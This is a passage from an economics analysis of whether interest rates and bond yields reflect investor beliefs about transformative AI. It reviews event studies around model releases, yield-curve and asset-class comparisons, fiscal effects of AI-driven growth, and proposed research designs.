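Investors may also need weeks to understand a new model. DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but the sharp fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares that commentators blamed on it came on 27 January, days after a three-day window around the release would have closed. Bond investors can react slowly even to much simpler news. Brooks, Katz and Lustig (2018), in *Post-FOMC Announcement Drift in U.S. Bond Markets*, found that Treasury yields keep drifting after the Fed changes its policy rate.

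AI may also affect rates between releases. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that beliefs about AI may shift through company earnings calls, rumours and the gradual spread of AI into daily life. The Minneapolis Fed's main channel, borrowing to build data centres, works over months. If these influences raised rates on days without a release, an event study would treat the rise as unrelated to AI. A fall in rates around releases is therefore compatible with AI having raised rates overall, though it isn't evidence for that.

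### Changes in belief and the level of belief

When Marginal Revolution reprinted the abstract of the September 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi, it took the reported fall in yields as a "No" to the title's question, whether markets believe in transformative AI. The July 2026 version concludes from the same fall that investors may take the possibility seriously.

The later reading is better supported. If no investor had thought about AI, its releases would not move bond yields. But a fall in yields does not show how likely investors think an extreme outcome is. Under the bound on yields, the thirty-year yield falls by about 8 basis points whether the chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years drops from 20% to 18% or from 2.4% to zero. The event study therefore cannot distinguish investors who still see an 18% chance from investors who now see none.

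The reverse problem arises with news that everyone expects. Suppose investors are confident that AI will transform the economy by 2040 and that the next model will be as good as its maker promised. If the model performs as expected, yields don't move when it is released. PIMCO notes that prices on release days reflect only how far a model beats or misses expectations. The lack of a reaction therefore doesn't show that investors dismiss AI.

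Adding up the yield changes around AI news does not give the level of AI expectations, because that level also depends on what investors believed before the first event and on how their beliefs shifted gradually on other days. Estimating it requires going back to the level of real rates and accounting for all the older drivers that affect them.

### Releases in 2026

The main event studies stop before 2026. Björkegren's data end in August 2025, Christensen and Rudebusch's data end in September 2025, and Andrews and Farboodi's list of releases ends in December 2025. PIMCO's July 2026 analysis comes closest to testing newer models. It counts 43 days since January 2023 with major releases from the same four companies and DeepSeek, but does not give the date of the last one. The real rate for years six to ten rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period, but fell by a total of about 100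 basis points on those 43 days.

That rate would typically move by a total of about 33 basis points over 43 days by chance, so a fall of 100 basis points is large. But PIMCO reports no placebo test and does not list its dates. It also manages bond funds, whose holdings gain value when rates fall, and it calls AI potentially "bond-bullish". Its numbers broadly agree with those in the academic studies, but they add little independent evidence.

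Single days in 2026 are even weaker evidence. On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year by 10 to 5.43%, although two inflation reports that day were worse than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to fears about AI. But moves of that size happen on more than one trading day in ten, and commentators can usually find an explanation after the fact. A calendar of major releases might well leave out that day, too.

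A proper test of the 2026 releases will have to deal with more closely spaced dates, since the number of release dates more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Windows of 61 days would leave almost no ordinary days for comparison. The test that shifts yields by 199 trading days can include only releases at least that old, so in early December 2026 it could cover releases only up to about the middle of February. An economist who wants to test the later ones now has to use random placebo dates and short windows, and should publish her list of dates before she looks at the yields.

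## Comparing maturities and asset classes

Yields fell around major AI releases, but a fall in one yield can have many causes. Investors might expect slower growth, workers might be putting more money into bonds, or the US government's finances might look safer. Each could lower the ten-year Treasury yield, but they differ in how they affect short and long bonds, ordinary and inflation-linked bonds, or public and private debt. By comparing several prices over the same days, an economist can rule out explanations that fit one price but not the others.

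### Patterns across maturities

A bond's yield averages the interest rates for every year until it matures. The table shows, in percentage points, how five changes in investors' expectations would affect average interest rates over different future periods, and therefore bond yields.

| What investors come to expect | Years 1–10 | Years 11–15 | Years 16–30 | Ten-year yield | Fifteen-year yield | Thirty-year yield |
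|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance that AI makes bonds worthless, all in years 11–15 | 0 | +4.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 | +0.7 |
| A constant 1% yearly chance that AI makes bonds worthless | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Growth half a point faster from year 11, with γ at 2 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Longer lives, which lower rates by 0.02 points more each year | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.45 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.3 |
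| A Fed policy rate one point higher for two years | +0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The thirty-year yield rises by 0.7 points whether investors expect a possible upheaval in years 11 to 15 or lasting faster growth from year 11. Forward rates distinguish the two cases, because the upheaval raises them only for those five years, while faster growth raises them from year 11 onward. Ageing has a gradual effect that grows with the horizon, and Fed policy mainly affects the first few years.

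Forward rates, including the rate for years 11 to 15, magnify liquidity premiums. A premium that adds 0.05 percentage points to the fifteen-year yield but nothing to the ten-year yield adds 0.15 points to that forward rate. The pattern also fades if investors disagree about when AI will arrive. A 20% chance of arrival spread over years 11 to 30 raises the forward rates for all those years by 1.1 points, much as lasting faster growth would.

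Andrews and Farboodi ran a version of this test and found that TIPS rates for years 11 to 20 all fell by about the same amount around releases. Only 1.3% of random sets of dates gave a larger fall. The size of the fall changed by just 0.0003 points for each extra year, which is well within what chance produces. A change in the odds of an upheaval in one particular year is therefore an unlikely cause, since it would have caused a dip around that year.

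The test is less strict than it looks. It starts at year 11 because the curve appeared roughly straight from about that point, which made a constant fall easier to find. A constant fall is also consistent with extra saving or a lower term premium.

Changes in short-term yields are harder to explain by beliefs about the distant future. TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the "faster" releases (those that brought forward Metaculus forecasts of general AI), and the fall in the two-year yield was statistically significant. A two-year bond matures before any boom expected in the 2030s begins. After these releases, investors may have expected the Fed to lower rates soon, because of AI or other news in the same weeks.

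### Two payments due on the same day

A smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance would also lower yields. To test for this, Andrews and Farboodi compared assets that pay out on the same date. In either future, the stochastic discount factor is zero, so every asset is worthless, whatever it promises to pay.

Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond that pays $100 in twenty years costs $40, and a TIPS that pays $100 at today's prices on the same date costs $60. If investors then see a 20% chance that money will be worthless by that date, both prices fall by a fifth, to $32 and $48, and the Treasury still costs two-thirds as much as the TIPS. If investors instead expect inflation to be 0.1 percentage points a year lower, the Treasury rises to about $40.80 and the TIPS stays at $60, so the ratio of their prices rises from 0.67 to 0.68.

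Around all 30 releases, the ratio hardly moved at short maturities but rose at longer ones. The rise was marginally significant from nine years, and the evidence grew stronger with maturity. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that a change in the chance of extinction or abundance cannot be the only reason yields fell. They suggest investors also lowered their long-run inflation expectations.

That conclusion is consistent with a large change in the chance of an extreme outcome. The ratio depends only on the gap between Treasury and TIPS yields, so it is another measure of breakeven inflation. A smaller chance of extinction could explain the whole fall in TIPS yields, and lower expected inflation could explain the additional fall in ordinary Treasury yields. A drop in TIPS liquidity would also raise the ratio.

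### Corporate bonds, default insurance, the dollar and shares

The same reasoning applies to a company's bond and a Treasury bond that mature on the same date. If investors become less afraid of extinction, both prices rise by the same proportion and the gap between their yields stays the same. The table compares the effects of this and four other possible causes of lower Treasury yields with what Andrews and Farboodi observed around faster releases.

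| Cause | TIPS yields | Gap between corporate and Treasury yields | Treasury-to-TIPS price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or abundance seems less likely | Down | No change | No change |
| People save more in every form | Down | Little change | Little change |
| Investors want only the safest assets | Down | Wider | Unclear |
| US government finances look safer | Down | Wider | Up, if expected inflation falls |
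| Expected inflation falls | Little change | Little change | Up |
| Observed around faster releases | Down | Slightly narrower, but not significantly | Up at the longest maturities |

Yields on investment-grade corporate bonds, which have a low risk of default, fell around faster releases much as Treasury yields did. This makes a cause that affects all bonds, such as more saving or lower expected Fed rates, more likely than one specific to Treasuries. Around slower releases, corporate yields hardly changed, but the gap between them and Treasury yields widened significantly. Investors may have worried that disappointing AI would hurt companies that had borrowed to invest in it.

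Credit default swaps are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price rises when default seems more likely. The price of five-year swaps on US government debt stayed close to its usual path, apart from some significant movements early in the windows around faster releases. The dollar weakened slightly, though the change was mostly insignificant. If foreign investors had rushed to buy Treasuries, the dollar should have strengthened. Treasury trading volumes did not change noticeably.

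The S&P 500 index and Nvidia's shares also showed little response, but this is weak evidence because share prices vary so much. If the S&P 500 typically moves by 1% a day, its average change over 61-day windows around 17 faster releases would be about 1.9% in either direction by chance alone. The average change would have to reach nearly 4% to stand out from chance. A 0.1-point fall in interest rates would raise the price of shares with a duration of 30 years by only about 3% if nothing else changed.

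Nvidia's shares are more volatile. If they typically move by 3% a day, an average change would have to exceed 11% to stand out. In Chen's model, raising the yearly chance of a singularity from zero to 1% almost triples the price of AI shares relative to dividends. If the price rose at a steady percentage rate over that range, each additional tenth of a percentage point would raise it by about 11%. Nvidia's weak response therefore rules out only a large increase in demand for AI shares as insurance.

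### The argument that AI makes Treasuries safer

Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in The Two Cents that good news about AI should lower Treasury yields because faster growth improves the government's finances. The value of government debt depends on future primary surpluses, the amount by which taxes exceed all spending other than interest. When incomes rise faster than prices, people move into higher tax brackets, so revenue grows slightly faster than the economy. Spending responds much less to growth, because Medicare and Medicaid costs depend mainly on the number of old people, and Social Security payments rise only with prices once a person has started to claim them.

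According to Congressional Budget Office rules of thumb, if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for ten years, federal revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion. The deficit over the decade widens by $388 billion, which is less than the revenue loss minus the spending reduction, probably mostly because interest costs are also lower.

Kung and colleagues project the US budget over thirty years under faster growth. An extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth raises the value of government debt by $1.3 trillion, or about 4%. An extra half point raises it by $6.5 trillion and reduces debt in 2055 from 172% of GDP to about 124%. These figures assume that faster growth raises real interest rates, which makes future surpluses less valuable today. If rates did not change, the gains would be about twice as large.

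In the main text, the $1.3 trillion gain would lower nominal Treasury yields by about 70 basis points, but in the notes the figure is 101. A drop of 101 basis points fits an average duration of four years, while a drop of 70 fits a duration of almost six. The estimates of how tax revenue responds to growth also differ, with 1% more GDP bringing in 1.07% more revenue in one place and 1.53% more in another.

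This explanation is attractive because it requires only small changes in belief. The three-day falls in the ten-year yield around the 17 releases in their sample add up to 112 basis points. They estimate that investors would have had to raise their forecast of annual productivity growth by only 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points in total to explain this. In Andrews and Farboodi's standard model, investors would have had to cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases.

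The estimated sensitivity is hard to reconcile with history. If each tenth of a point of growth moved yields by 70 basis points, a slowdown of half a point would have raised them by about 3.5 percentage points, but yields fell when productivity growth slowed after the early 2000s. A possible explanation is Lustig's (2026) argument in *America's Risky Debt* that before the pandemic investors trusted future taxpayers to cover deficits, and that almost all the response of Treasury yields to deficit news dates from after 2020. The high sensitivity may therefore be recent, which leaves only a few years of data to test it.

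The gains also depend on Congress. After the surpluses of the late 1990s, tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the extra revenue within a few years. In *The silent wager*, a study from the German state-owned bank KfW, Bales (2026) simulates the same effect and finds that AI could reduce the debt ratio without austerity, but warns that wasted investment and changes in fiscal policy could limit the gain. AI might also shift income from wages to company profits, which the United States taxes more lightly. Revenue would then grow more slowly than the rules of thumb imply.

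### Whether default insurance refutes it

Andrews and Farboodi test the fiscal explanation with the price of default insurance. If AI made US debt safer, that insurance should become cheaper around releases, but its price hardly changed. They add that the five-year Treasury yield did fall, so the five-year insurance covers a maturity at which there was a fall to explain. Unless AI made companies safer too, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened around faster releases, but the gap didn't widen.

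Earlier research on deficits suggests that AI could ease investors' fears about government debt without making default insurance cheaper. In *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?*, Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig found that Treasury yields rise on days with major deficit-increasing bills, which they attribute to higher expected inflation, a higher term premium and a lower convenience yield. According to Lustig, deficit news has no systematic effect on default insurance. Investors seem to fear that inflation will erode what the government owes them, but still expect to be paid on time.

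Fiscal news can raise the price of default insurance if it frightens investors enough. In September 2022 the British government announced £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts. The ten-year yield rose from about 3.5% to above 4.5% within four trading days, and the price of insurance against a British default jumped. The average AI release had a much smaller effect on yields, so a flat insurance price after a release is not strong evidence against the fiscal explanation.

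If fiscal news works through inflation and the term premium, the corporate bond evidence is also weaker. Kung and colleagues estimate that a fall of 101 basis points in the Treasury yield would consist of 39 points from lower expected inflation, 44 from a lower term premium and 17 from a higher convenience yield. In the same proportions, the convenience yield would account for less than two points of a ten-point fall, too little to detect in the noisy gap between corporate and Treasury yields.

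Splitting yields into breakeven inflation and real yields gives a better test, but the results are mixed. In Björkegren's results for closed-model releases, lower breakeven inflation accounts for about 45% of the fall in the thirty-year Treasury yield, close to the 39% that Kung and colleagues' split implies. But in Andrews and Farboodi's data, breakeven inflation fell at every maturity around slower releases, but only at the longest maturities around faster ones. If AI progress reduced fear of inflation by improving public finances, the larger fall should have come around the faster releases.

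According to Lustig, deficit news has no systematic effect on short-term rates, but the two-year TIPS yield also fell around faster releases. Better public finances may therefore explain part of the fall in long yields, but probably not all of it.

An economist could test the fiscal explanation more directly by comparing an ordinary Treasury bond with a synthetic one. The synthetic bond combines a TIPS with an inflation swap, a contract that exchanges inflation-linked payments for fixed ones, to produce fixed dollar payments. Investors pay more for the ordinary Treasury because it is easier to sell and to use as collateral. This advantage, called the convenience yield, is usually 10 to 40 basis points. Acharya and Laarits measured it this way during the 2025 tariff dispute, according to the NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*. The same measurement around AI releases would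 show whether Treasuries gained value relative to their synthetic copies.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' spending on data centres reflects their beliefs about AI. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer those beliefs from capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend about $1.09 trillion in 2027.

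The calculation assumes that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the companies then owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend about $2,452 billion. In the model, $155 billion of this replaces old equipment, $1,047 billion expands the stock to $1,667 billion, and $1,250 billion maintains the larger stock for three more years. The companies want 2.7 times as much equipment, which makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

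Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. By 2030, AI would have added 5% to GDP if neither jump happens, 20% if one does and 58% if both do. After 2030, they assume a 4% chance of a jump each year.

Expectations of such jumps would raise the safe interest rate only slightly. In their long-run case, AI dominates the economy and each jump nearly doubles consumption. A 4% yearly chance of a jump adds about 3.7 points to expected annual growth. With risk aversion at 3 and a moderate willingness to shift spending over time, the safe rate rises only half a point, from 3.63% to 4.16%, because investors save against the possibility that the jumps never come. They estimate that faster growth would make US debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise. The observed Treasury yield would then rise by only 0.1 to 0.3 points,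 far too little to detect by subtracting the effects of the older drivers.

This offset is much smaller than the one in The Two Cents. Wachter and Wachter expect two extra percentage points of growth to lower the government's default premium by 20 to 40 basis points, while Kung and colleagues expect a tenth of a point to lower yields by 70 basis points. The first estimate covers only default risk, while the second covers every way better public finances could raise the value of debt. Even so, the difference shows how uncertain the size of the fiscal effect is.

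The capital spending figures measure what company managers believe, and managers can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or that each company may be investing as if it will win the whole market. When they apply the calculation to each company separately, the implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the method a good measure of AI firms' beliefs but notes that it relies on many assumptions, including ones about market power and the probability of future jumps.

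The 4% yearly chance is the weakest estimate. Wachter and Wachter derive it from the S&P 500's low dividend yield, which they take to imply dividend growth of about 7% a year. They attribute all of that growth to AI, but dividends would probably grow somewhat without it. Also, in their model of interest rates, the value of all wealth stays at 49.5 times consumption whatever the chance of a jump, because the effects of higher expected growth and a higher required return cancel out. High share valuations would not be evidence about AI in that model.

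AI companies' borrowing can also raise long-term yields, regardless of what bond investors believe about transformative AI. The Dallas Fed (2026) cites Wall Street estimates that AI-related companies will issue about $300 billion of investment-grade bonds this year. Many of these bonds are long-dated, so they could add as much interest-rate risk to the market as $360 billion of ten-year bonds, about an eighth of what new Treasury bonds add. If investors treat these bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries, yields on both should rise together.

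The gap between yields on AI companies' bonds and on Treasuries helps to check whether AI borrowing is raising Treasury yields. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that since AI companies began borrowing more heavily in autumn 2025, yields on many of their bonds have risen relative to Treasuries, towards more typical corporate levels. The more these bonds resemble ordinary corporate debt, the less they compete with Treasuries, so the borrowing is likely to raise AI companies' own costs more than the government's.

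### Three further designs

Each of these designs would rule out causes that the existing studies cannot.

| Design | Causes it would rule out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare Treasuries with foreign government bonds around AI news | Worldwide changes in saving, growth or demand for safe assets | Daily yields, currency forward prices and the supply of bonds in each country |
| Match households' saving to their beliefs about AI | Fed policy, government debt and foreign reserves, which affect believers and sceptics alike | Repeated surveys linked to bank or tax records |
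| Match changes in yields to long-range forecasts | Market news that leaves forecasts of AI's effects unchanged | Frequent forecasts of growth, extinction and incomes from many people |

Comparing countries is most useful for testing the fiscal explanation. American AI companies pay much of their tax in the United States, so AI should improve US public finances more than Germany's, and Treasury yields should fall relative to German ones. If AI instead makes people everywhere save more, yields in both countries should fall together. To make the bonds comparable, an economist would convert the German payments into dollars at exchange rates fixed in advance. Lustig similarly argues that problems in the US Treasury market were not the only cause of the rise in American yields in March 2020, because British, French and German yields rose too.

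Differences in bond supply could distort the comparison. Du, Keerati and Schreger (2025) found that the convenience yield on medium- and long-term Treasuries has turned negative, and they identify the relative supply of US and foreign government bonds as a key cause. Measuring yield changes in short windows around AI news would reduce this problem, because bond supply changes slowly. A more serious limitation is that the comparison removes any effect AI has on all countries equally. If AI expectations raised real rates by 0.5 percentage points worldwide and by another 0.2 in the United States, the comparison would find only the 0.2. The method could show which mechanism is at work but could not measure AI's total effect.

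The household design tests the standard model's premise that people who expect to be richer save less. Researchers would ask the same people every year when they expect transformative AI, how they think it will affect their own incomes and whether they think humanity will survive it. They would then compare changes in those answers with changes in saving. Someone who expects AI to enrich shareholders and take her job should save more, as in Maresca's model of workers who buy bonds, even if she also expects the economy to boom.

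People who believe in AI tend to differ from others in age, income and profession, so simply comparing the two groups' saving could mislead. An experiment would avoid this by giving a random half of the sample expert forecasts about AI, as researchers in Malawi did with information about people's chances of survival. If the forecasts changed saving by two percentage points of income and saving rates typically varied by 20 points between households, the study would need about 1,600 households in each group. If the forecasts persuaded only a quarter of their readers, it would need about 25,000 in each group. The analysis would also have to give more weight to wealthy households, because their saving has more influence on interest rates.

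Better forecasts would help explain what investors learn from a release. Andrews and Farboodi used a question about when general AI will arrive to sort releases, but interest rates also depend on what AI does afterwards. Metaculus has a question about when world output will first grow by 30% in a year, but only 144 people had answered it by June 2026. Another question, about the time between an early form of general AI and superintelligence, had 344 participants, while the one Andrews and Farboodi used had more than 1,900. With so few participants, one person changing their forecast can move the median.

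Betting markets might attract more people, but their prices would badly understate the chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose traders see a 20% chance of growth above 30% and expect a dollar to be worth a hundredth as much to them in that future as it would otherwise. A contract that pays if the boom happens would then cost about 0.25% as much as one that pays the same amount whether or not it happens. Anyone who read this price as a probability would think the boom was almost impossible. A bet on extinction would be worth nothing at any probability, since nobody could collect the winnings.

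Forecasting sites that reward accuracy with points avoid some of this problem, and they could include questions about interest rates. For example, they could ask users to predict the ten-year TIPS yield in 2035, once assuming general AI arrives by 2032 and once assuming it does not. The difference between the answers would show whether forecasters expect AI to raise or lower real rates, which economists' models disagree about. Bond investors may not share the forecasters' views, so researchers would need to ask managers of large bond portfolios the same two questions.
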